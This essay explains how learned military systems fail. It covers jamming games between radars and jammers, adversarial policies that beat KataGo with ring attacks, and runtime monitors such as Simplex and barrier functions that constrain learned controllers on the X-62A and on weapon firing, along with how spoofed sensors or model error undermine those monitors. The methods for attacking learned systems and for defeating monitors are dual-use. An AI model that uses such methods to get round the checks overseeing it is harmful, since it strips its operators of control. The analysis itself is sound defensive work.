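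Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues studied a radio link instead of a radar in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their program learned to adjust its power, channel and way of encoding data, and maintained a high data rate as the jammer changed its policy.

### A game with two bands

A much simpler game shows why predictable choices are dangerous. Suppose a radar can transmit in band A or band B, and a jammer can block only one of them. Before each pulse, each chooses a band without access to the other's choice. The radar uses A with probability *p*.

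If the jammer blocks A, it succeeds with probability *p*. If it blocks B, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. A jammer that has worked out *p* will block the likelier band, so its chance of success is

max(p, 1 − p)

At *p* = 0.7 the jammer succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Its success rate is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it succeeds half the time whatever it does. If the jammer also chooses evenly at random, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

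As well as using both bands equally often, a radar must choose between them at random for each pulse, whatever came before. If it alternates between A and B, it uses each for half its pulses, but a jammer that remembers the last pulse will block every one. People are bad at choosing randomly. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes players who tend to repeat a winning move and switch after a loss, which an observant opponent can exploit. A radar can use a random number generator, provided that the enemy can't predict its output.

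An opponent may also be able to infer what a radar is optimising for from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models an enemy radar as maximising some unknown quantity within a budget. The observer presents the radar with a series of situations, records how its waveform changes, and infers what it is maximising. The method assumes perfect measurements of both the situations and the waveforms, which would be hard to get in a war.

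The best mix of bands can be uneven. Suppose a clear pulse is worth 1 point in band A but only half a point in band B, which gives a poorer picture, and a jammed pulse is worth nothing. If the radar uses A with probability *p*, it scores 0.5 × (1 − *p*) on average when the jammer blocks A and *p* when the jammer blocks B. The radar does best when these scores are equal, because the jammer then gains nothing by preferring one band. They are equal at *p* = 1/3, so the radar should use A, its better band, only a third of the time. The jammer should block A two-thirds of the time.

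The game also assumes that the jammer has to guess the radar's frequency. Liu and colleagues note that modern jammers can detect it within tens of nanoseconds, while each part of the simulated radar pulse lasts 3,000 nanoseconds. A jammer that can retune that quickly could cover most of the pulse without guessing, so the 50 per cent limit wouldn't apply.

### What the owner can still guarantee

If a radar chooses between bands A and B by a fair coin toss before each pulse, its next pulse is unpredictable, but its owner can still predict its overall behaviour. It will never transmit outside the two bands, and in 1,000 pulses it will use A between 469 and 531 times, with 95 per cent confidence. A jammer that guesses the band each time will block a number of pulses in the same range, whatever algorithm it uses.

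The owner can limit a learning radar in a similar way. Engineers write a list of approved waveforms, and the program can change how often it uses each one but can't add to the list. The radar that Liu and colleagues simulated has 81 patterns. Engineers could test each one for interference with friendly radios or civil aviation, and could also test all 6,561 ordered pairs. A filter or simple monitor outside the learning program can enforce the list, an approach engineers have also tried with learned flight software.

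A second limit protects the radar's performance. The two-band radar could be allowed to learn freely as long as its probability of using each band always stays between 0.4 and 0.6. A jammer that has to guess the band of each pulse would then block at most 60 per cent of pulses on average, even if it had the learning algorithm and a full record of what the radar had done so far.

The limit also prevents the radar from fully exploiting a weak jammer. If the jammer stays on band A, an unrestricted radar can learn to escape every time, while the restricted one escapes only 60 per cent of the time. If the lowest permitted probability is *f*, neither the jammer nor the radar can succeed more than 1 − *f* of the time. The owner therefore has to decide how much risk of jamming to accept for a chance to exploit a weak opponent.

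### When both sides learn

Suppose now that each side shifts towards whichever band would work better against the other's current habits. A standard rule for this, called multiplicative weights, is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(η × advantage of A)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The advantage of A is its chance of success minus B's. If the radar uses A with probability *x* and the jammer blocks A with probability *y*, the radar's advantage from A is (1 − *y*) − *y* = 1 − 2*y*, and the jammer's advantage from blocking A is *x* − (1 − *x*) = 2*x* − 1.

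The example starts with *x* = 0.6, *y* = 0.5 and η = 1. The jammer blocks both bands equally often, so the radar gains nothing by changing. But the radar uses A more often than B, so blocking A gives the jammer an advantage of 0.2. Its odds of blocking A rise from 1 to e^0.2 = 1.22, which raises the probability to 55 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives this table.

| Step | Radar uses A | Jammer blocks A | Jammer's chance of success |
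|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 60% | 51% |
| 4 | 46% | 65% | 49% |
| 6 | 33% | 57% | 47% |
| 8 | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| 10 | 44% | 24% | 53% |
| 12 | 70% | 25% | 40% |
| 14 | 84% | 47% | 48% |

The jammer moves towards A because the radar favours it. The radar then moves to B, the jammer follows, and the radar returns to A. After 14 steps they are at about the same point in the cycle, but the radar now uses A 84 per cent of the time. A jammer that stopped learning then and blocked only A would succeed on 84 per cent of the next pulses.

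The cycle widens because the steps are so large. At η = 0.1 a cycle takes about 126 steps, and the radar's lean towards A grows by only about 17 per cent each time. As the steps shrink towards zero, the widening disappears and the following quantity stays constant:

x(1 − x) × y(1 − y)

Here the product begins at 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06. Neither *x*(1 − *x*) nor *y*(1 − *y*) can exceed 0.25, so neither can fall below 0.24. Both probabilities therefore always stay between 40 and 60 per cent, and the two sides keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it.

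*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version of this result for a large family of learning rules, including this one, in games where one side's gain is the other's loss and the equilibrium uses every available action. From almost any starting point, the players' strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began. The proof shows that a quantity like the one above stays constant, which keeps the players in a bounded region, and that the learning process neither shrinks nor expands the set of possible states. A theorem by Henri Poincaré then implies that the players keep coming back.

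The average of their choices over time does converge to the equilibrium. An owner who looked only at a month's totals might see that the radar used both bands equally and conclude that it was playing well, even though a jammer could exploit patterns in its minute-to-minute choices.

Some games do settle. If band B were useless to the radar, for example, the radar would learn to always use band A, and the jammer would learn to block it. The radar would be predictable but would have no better option.

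How fast each side learns also affects the outcome. In *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025) simulated a radio link with ten channels. One jammer swept across the band in a fixed pattern, while a second used a neural network to choose three neighbouring channels to attack. The user normally updated its policy ten times as often as the second jammer, and got about 10 per cent more data through than a method that aims for the Nash equilibrium. About 95 per cent of the user's transmissions got through when the second jammer's policy stayed fixed, compared with 70 per cent when that jammer learned as fast as the user.

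The user can do better than the equilibrium only because the jammer has not yet found its own best strategy. That advantage may be temporary, since an enemy can also buy a faster computer.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

With three options on each side, learning can become much harder to predict. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players who repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors. Each player gradually favours moves that have done better than its average result. The game resembles a contest in which each of three jamming techniques defeats one waveform and fails against another.

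A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Sato and colleagues varied the number of points, ε, that one player gains and the other loses in a tie. When ε was 0, the players' strategies followed regular orbits. The researchers published measurements for five starting points, and found chaos from three of them at ε = 0.25 and from four at ε = 0.5.

Chaos here means that a small error in measuring the players' current strategies grows exponentially:

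error after time t ≈ initial error × e^(λt)

From one starting point at ε = 0.25, λ was 0.049. An initial error of one in a million would then grow to one in ten after about 235 units of the model's time. Making the initial error 1,000 times smaller would delay this by only 141 units. Regular and chaotic paths also lie extremely close together, so an observer may not be able to tell which kind the players are following.

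Each player's average score was the same as at the equilibrium, although scores varied more. Sato and colleagues suggest that chaos may protect a learner, because an opponent can't predict chaotic play by extrapolating, as it could with a regular cycle. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos.

This reassurance about average scores depends on the learning rule. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* finds that in a different setting, where many players share resources and learn in steps of fixed size, chaos makes the players do worse than at equilibrium even on average. *Coupled Replicator Equations* finds that players who gradually forget old results can also fall into repeating cycles or a different type of chaos.

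Learning may be less likely to settle in larger games. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studied randomly generated games with many moves and found that some learners settled, some cycled, and others behaved essentially at random. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) found that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. A battle with dozens of radars and jammers has many players, but its rewards are not random as they are in these games, so the result is only suggestive.

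None of this work establishes that radars in service behave chaotically. The theorem on cycles assumes that:

- the players learn continuously, in infinitely small steps;
- the rewards never change and are exactly opposed;
- each player knows how well every option would do on average, including the ones it didn't use.

A real radar sends separate pulses, detects only some of the jammer's actions, and faces a target that moves and may leave. Its owner can also reset the program or turn learning off. The cycles and chaos are better treated as a warning that two algorithms that are predictable on their own can behave erratically together. Testing either one against a scripted opponent would not reveal this.

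Chaotic learning does not change the list of permitted actions. The players in the model of Sato and colleagues only ever play rock, paper or scissors. Likewise, a radar with 81 approved patterns will use only those patterns, however erratically its choices among them change. Limits on how often it uses each pattern also hold if something outside the learning program enforces them.

### How a waveform can affect what the system shoots

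The learning described so far changes only what a radar transmits. Separate rules determine which objects to shoot, and they can stay fixed while the radar adapts. This distinction may matter legally, because the draft text in the UN talks contains a clause on learning in real time.

A radar's choice of waveforms can affect firing decisions, because the firing rules apply to tracks and the quality of a track depends on the waveforms that produced it. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) describes a radar as having five levels, from raw signals up to the overall mission. Each level has its own loop of sensing and acting, and information passes between levels.

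Suppose a system may fire only at objects closing faster than 200 metres a second, and a friendly jet is approaching at 150. The radar measures the jet's range twice, one second apart, and takes the difference as its speed. If each range has a typical error of 10 metres, the speed has a typical error of √2 × 10, or about 14 metres a second. The measured speed will exceed 200 about once in 5,000 measurements.

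Now suppose the radar learns to avoid jamming by using pulses that cover a narrower band of frequencies. Such pulses generally measure range less precisely. If the range error doubles to 20 metres, the speed error doubles to 28 metres a second, and the jet will appear to exceed the limit about once in 26 attempts. That makes the risk to the jet almost 200 times higher under the same firing rule.

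The learning program might score this as a success. Liu and colleagues scored their radar on SINR, and Wang and colleagues scored theirs largely on SINR and on whether the radar had escaped the jammer's frequency. Neither score includes track accuracy. A jammer that exploited such a score could jam the precise waveforms hardest, lowering their scores and pushing the radar towards the imprecise ones.

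A radar that learns which waveform to use may also settle on one that a deceptive jammer can easily copy. The system could then build a convincing track of an object that doesn't exist, like the one a Patriot battery fired at in April 2003.

Designers can reduce the danger by making the firing rule depend on the quality of the track. For example, they might require the measured speed to exceed 200 metres a second by three times its typical error. With an error of 28 metres a second, the system would fire only above about 285, and the friendly jet's measured speed would exceed that about once in a million attempts. But the measured speed of a hostile missile flying at 250 would also fall below the threshold about nine times in ten. The jammer would then protect the missile without hiding it, by making the speed measurement too imprecise for the system to fire.

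Because the list of approved waveforms is short, engineers can measure the speed error of each one at several strengths of jamming. They can then remove the waveforms that are too imprecise to support a decision to fire, or allow them only for searching. The radar would have fewer ways to escape jamming, but its owner could estimate the worst track it is likely to produce under the conditions tested.

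## Go programs trained against their attackers

Engineers can't test a large neural network in every situation it might face, the way they can test every waveform on a short list. A common alternative is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacks in the hope that it learns to resist them. The best measurements of how well this works come from experiments on KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go.

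Go is very different from air defence, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and researchers can practise against a copy of the program as often as they like. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a weapon would fail, or how hard an enemy would have to work to make it fail. But they show whether training on known attacks makes a very strong learned system reliable against new ones. Go ought to favour the defender, because KataGo normally plays far better than any human and its opponent can only place a stone or pass.

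### KataGo's usual strength

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

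In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* values that at about 18 points. Shin had asked for the head start because he thought no human could beat the program in an even game.

### An attacker that loses to amateurs

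An adversarial policy is a strategy that someone has trained to make a particular opponent fail, whether or not it works against anyone else. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find such strategies against KataGo. They could feed any position into KataGo's network and read its output, but they could not see the numbers inside the network. The training worked as follows:

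1. The attacking program started with random settings and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
2. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that trains against itself assumes instead that its opponent plays as it does.
3. It began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it was winning often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

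The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule, outside the network, that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. With this rule in place, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

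A thousand losses in a row by one attacker would normally justify 95 per cent confidence that it wins fewer than about 0.3 per cent of games, but that figure doesn't apply to other attackers. Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the protected program, and the new attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo used no search. None of these wins relied on an early pass, so the fixed rule had held, but the new attacker had found a different weakness.

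The attacking program places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround them with a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, which an amateur would see, but its network treats the ring as safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

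More search helped KataGo surprisingly little. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent. That figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent.

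The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. By the original estimate, training it took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

People could also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three against a later version. Other players have used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs.

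### Average and worst case

Let *L(s)* be the chance that a program loses to strategy *s*, and *q(s)* the share of its games in which it meets that strategy. Then

average loss rate = Σ q(s) × L(s)

worst-case loss rate = max L(s)

Suppose dangerous rings turn up by chance in one game in 10,000, and the program loses all of those games and wins the rest. Its average loss rate is 0.01 per cent, but an opponent who can build the ring on purpose wins every time. The worst case does not depend on *q(s)*, the share of ordinary play that uses strategy *s*, so a strategy that ordinary players almost never use can still be the best one for an attacker. Designers of decoys for missile warheads can exploit the same difference between a defence's average and worst-case performance.

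Self-play mainly improves a program's average play, because the program gets little practice in positions that rarely occur. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the program's network had learned a shortcut for counting the empty points next to a group. The shortcut passes information between neighbouring stones and would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. The developer was over 70 per cent confident that the flaw came from a combination of the network's design and a shortage of ring positions in its training.

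### Three attempts to fix it

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

The KataGo project was already using the simplest defence. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, began from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, except against versions that used almost no search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move.

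Tseng and colleagues did the same to the December 2023 version. They also found a new weakness, unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The developer added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024 the ring attacker's win rate had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the other attacker lost all 200 of its test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75 per cent of its games.

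The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself to preserve its general skill. The final version reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against, but it often lost to the attacker from the last round, which it had not seen. It also lost to an attacker trained separately, without access to any of the intermediate versions of KataGo.

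The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo at the time used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a ring attacker beat it too. This is evidence against the part of the developer's explanation that concerned the network's design. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

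The last column of the results table compares the total computing used to produce each attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built on, with the total used to produce the program it attacked.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
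| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because that program had relatively little training. Most of the attacker's computing went into the original attack on KataGo, and adapting that attack took less computing than training the transformer.

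With the defences in place, new attackers generally won less often than the original one had, and some failed once the program searched more. But none of the defences gave KataGo's owner a win rate that would hold against the next attacker. To people, the successful ring attacks looked like minor variations on one idea. A beginner who had learned to stop one could probably have stopped the others, but the network had to learn each variation separately.

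KataGo does have hard limits, such as never playing an illegal move, which ordinary software enforces. That limit doesn't protect it from the ring attack, because all of its blunders are legal moves. Likewise, a weapon that relies on machine learning could stay within its limits and still fire at a friendly aircraft.

### Later evidence

KataGo itself switched to transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports much stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The announcement describes ordinary games, and the attacks in the table predate these networks, so neither shows whether a new attacker would succeed. The earlier transformer's defeat is a reason not to assume the new design has solved the problem.

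Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together. Three established attack methods succeeded 45 to 62 per cent of the time against the original model and 7 to 25 per cent of the time after the training. That is a large improvement, but it does not limit what a new method could do. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests protections against malicious instructions hidden in the data that AI agents read, found that fixed restrictions on where an agent's inputs may come from held up better than attempts to detect malicious text.

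### Would an enemy get this much practice?

A weapons designer could reply that no enemy could practise like this, and the reply is strong if the weapon's software stays secret. The original attacker trained for 545 million steps and made little progress for the first few hundred GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for a day). An enemy that can only watch a defence in battle may see a few dozen engagements, and can't pause one to test how the computer would respond to a different missile.

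Having few chances to attack the real system is less of an obstacle if the enemy can practise on something similar, such as a captured system, an exported version or a simulation. When Wang and colleagues tried their attacker, without further training, against two other strong Go programs, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against the other. People who understood the idea behind the attack did much better against other programs. An enemy might use a substitute to discover a type of weakness, and then need only a few real attempts to exploit it.

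KataGo's history is also a reason for caution about a clean service record. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before they did. Ordinary opponents rarely stumble on such a weakness, but someone who searches systematically may find it.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

A second reply is that a defence doesn't have to be perfect, because nobody will carry out an attack that takes too many resources. Tseng and colleagues use this idea in one of their definitions of robustness, which is the least computing anyone would need to train an attacker that wins at a given rate. But experiments can only show that this amount is no higher than some figure. If researchers spend 1,000 GPU-days and find no such attacker, a better method might still succeed in 100.

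The cost didn't rise steadily as KataGo's training continued, either. These are the amounts of extra training that the ring attackers needed, once the researchers had an earlier attacker to build on:

| Version of KataGo | Extra training | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% |

The last attack took about 0.7 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. Tseng and colleagues think the December attack was slow partly because of how they trained it, so the figures don't prove that KataGo became easier to beat. But they also don't support the idea that each patch makes the next attack require more computing. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, 293 GPU-days would cost about $7,000. An enemy attacking a real weapon would probably have to spend far more on getting access to a good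 copy than on computing, so secrecy may do more than adversarial training to make attacks expensive.

Once a defender knows about an attack, learning to resist it can take much less computation than finding it did. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282, about one-eighteenth as much. An owner who finds attacks before the enemy does can therefore fix them with relatively little computation. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks, which might eventually cover enough of the possibilities.

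They also suggest a defence that updates itself while attackers are still learning. All the attacks described here relied on a frozen copy of the program, so this online adaptation would remove the attacker's fixed target, but the owner would no longer have a fixed program to test.

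## A safety monitor over learned flight software

KataGo's network kept losing to new attacks, but the fixed rule that researchers placed outside it still stopped it from passing too early. Aircraft engineers use the same idea, called runtime assurance, for machines that could kill someone. A simple, verified monitor checks what a complex controller is about to do and overrides it when the aircraft nears a limit. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and its response are safe, not that the controller is.

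American F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can override the human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for a recovery. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

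### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, developers loaded learned air combat programs, called agents, into its computers and let them fly it over several days in California, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

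TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code, an average of about 5,000 between flights. A good flight was therefore weak evidence of how the next version would behave. Even if the software had not changed, 21 flights without a violation would give 95 per cent confidence only that violations occur on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights.

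The team therefore needed protection that didn't depend on the agents' record. Software limits called safety trips kept the jet within an allowed range of manoeuvres, helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft, and blocked unauthorised use of weapons. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disengage the agent. The team also started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, leaving a safety pilot very little time to react.

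Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. TWZ adds that the agents broke no training rules. This may be because the agents behaved well, because the safety trips corrected them, or both. An earlier agent had beaten a human pilot in all five of its simulated fights, but The Washington Times (2024) notes that its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

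Neither DARPA nor the Air Force said who won the real dogfights. The programme's manager told Defense One (2024) that the purpose was to find a way to test such agents safely. The head of the Air Force's test pilot school said at the time that no civil or military process existed for certifying learned software that controls an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues think runtime assurance could provide such a process fairly soon, because inspectors could concentrate on the monitor.

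The X-62A's flights up to 2023 left out much of what makes combat difficult, including real sensors, contested surroundings and uncooperative adversaries, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In April 2026 the Air Force added a real sensor, an infrared pod. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent used the pod's data to intercept a live T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. That month the Air Force also tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. A safety pilot still flies on every test, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

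Other aircraft now fly with nobody aboard. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave general orders to an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet, whose software worked out the manoeuvres. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready uncrewed aircraft of this class by 2032. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that software from the company Shield AI flew several of them in formation later that month. Because nobody is aboard to press a switch, these aircraft have to rely more on automatic limits.

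### An untrusted controller, a backup and a switch

The best-known design for runtime assurance is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has three parts:

- An untrusted controller does the job. It can be a neural network, a human or anything else.
- A verified backup controller keeps the vehicle safe, even if it has to abandon the job.
- A monitor with a switch decides which of the two is in control.

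Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers and to update software on a running system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The X-62A team had much the same need.

Before each action, the monitor predicts where the action would take the aircraft. If the backup could still keep the aircraft safe from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over. This is stricter than checking only whether the aircraft is within its limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

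A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. An aircraft that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one, because at each step either the controller's action leads to another recoverable state or the backup acts and keeps the aircraft in one.

This argument doesn't depend on how the controller chose its action, so it holds for a network retrained overnight and for one that learns in flight, provided that the controller can't alter the monitor or the backup. Engineers don't have to verify the safety limits again each time the controller changes. They still have to test whether the controller does its job, because it can obey every limit and still lose a dogfight.

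The monitor's calculations can be fast. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used Simplex to supervise a learned controller for a mobile robot. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The controller's freedom depended on the size of the region the engineers could certify as recoverable. If the backup controller is hard to analyse, the monitor has to step in early, even when the vehicle is in no real danger.

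### The barrier condition

A sudden switch to the backup can be rough on an aircraft and its crew. A barrier function tightens the limit gradually instead. It is a number, *h(x)*, that measures the safety margin when the aircraft is in state *x*, meaning its position, speed and so on. The aircraft is safe when *h(x)* ≥ 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the rule that the monitor enforces. In its simplest form, it allows only actions for which

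dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the margin's rate of change, and the positive number α sets how quickly the controller may use up the margin.

Let *h* be the aircraft's height above a floor, with α = 0.1 per second. At 500 metres above the floor, the aircraft may descend at no more than 0.1 × 500 = 50 metres a second. At 100 metres the limit is 10 metres a second, and at the floor it is zero. If the controller always descends as fast as it can, the height after *t* seconds is

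h = 500 × e^(−0.1t)

The height halves about every seven seconds but never reaches zero. The rule also helps if a gust pushes the aircraft below the floor. At 20 metres below, *h* is −20, so the aircraft must climb at at least 2 metres a second.

A larger α gives the controller more freedom, but the aircraft must be able to pull out in time. On the steepest permitted descent, it has to slow its fall at a rate of α²h. With α = 0.1 and 500 metres of height, that is 5 metres per second squared, or about half a g. With α = 0.5, the aircraft could descend at 250 metres per second and would then need to pull nearly 13 g. An F-16 can't take that much, so it would go through the floor even though the inequality permitted its descent.

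Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided this problem by building the margin from a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. Their monitor repeatedly predicts the turn and finds the smallest margin along the way. It then blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At a limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

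The safety monitor was tested on the X-62A in September 2024, in five flights with 14 test points. The limits included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a virtual fence, and a human pilot tried to break them. The floor, ceiling and fence held every time. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down because control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup.

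A stubborn pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved program because the argument for the monitor is the same for both, but using one doesn't provide evidence from an AI agent in flight. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier monitor over a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the X-62A.

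### What the guarantee assumes

The monitor depends on an accurate measurement of the aircraft's position. Suppose the altimeter reads 150 metres too high. When the jet is really 100 metres above the floor, the monitor calculates a margin of 250 metres and permits a descent of 25 metres a second instead of 10. It would let the jet level off 150 metres below the floor. Engineers can raise the floor by 150 metres to compensate, but only if they know that the error will never be larger. They can often estimate the size of an ordinary fault, but an enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals can choose the size of the error.

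The monitor also needs a good enough model of the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues treated the jet as a single point and ignored the wind. The monitor never commanded more than their 4 g limit, but the jet briefly exceeded it by fractions of a g because its controls responded differently from the model. A slightly lower command limit would have prevented this. Engineers can also include a range of possible gusts and modelling errors in the proof, though this makes the monitor more cautious.

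Finally, the backup must work whenever the monitor triggers it. A level turn is no use if another aircraft is in the way. Limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system with separate monitors for the ground and for a virtual fence, in which the aircraft might avoid the ground by crossing the fence. A single monitor could search for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it is more expensive to develop.

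*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a study of the hazards in flying a neural network under a monitor, assumed daylight, planned flights, a human safety pilot and no adversary. Test teams can arrange for many of these assumptions to hold, but a defensive weapon can't count on any of them.

### Putting the monitor on a weapon

On a weapon, the monitor would sit between the software that chooses targets and the circuit that fires. The software could adapt in any way its designers liked, but it would only propose shots, and the monitor would allow or block each one.

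Of the five kinds of limit that an owner can set, all except target type have a margin that a simple monitor can calculate:

| Limit | Margin *h* |
|---|---|
| Number of shots | Shots left after this one |
| Time | Seconds until permission expires |
| Rate of fire | Seconds since the last shot, minus the required gap |
| Area | Angle between the line of fire and the nearest forbidden sector |

The monitor can take the smallest of these margins and allow the shot only if that margin is zero or more. If the crew have authorised four shots, the fourth leaves a margin of zero and a fifth would make it −1. Retraining the targeting software doesn't affect this calculation, so the owner could update the software every week and keep the same evidence for these limits, as long as the updates didn't change the monitor.

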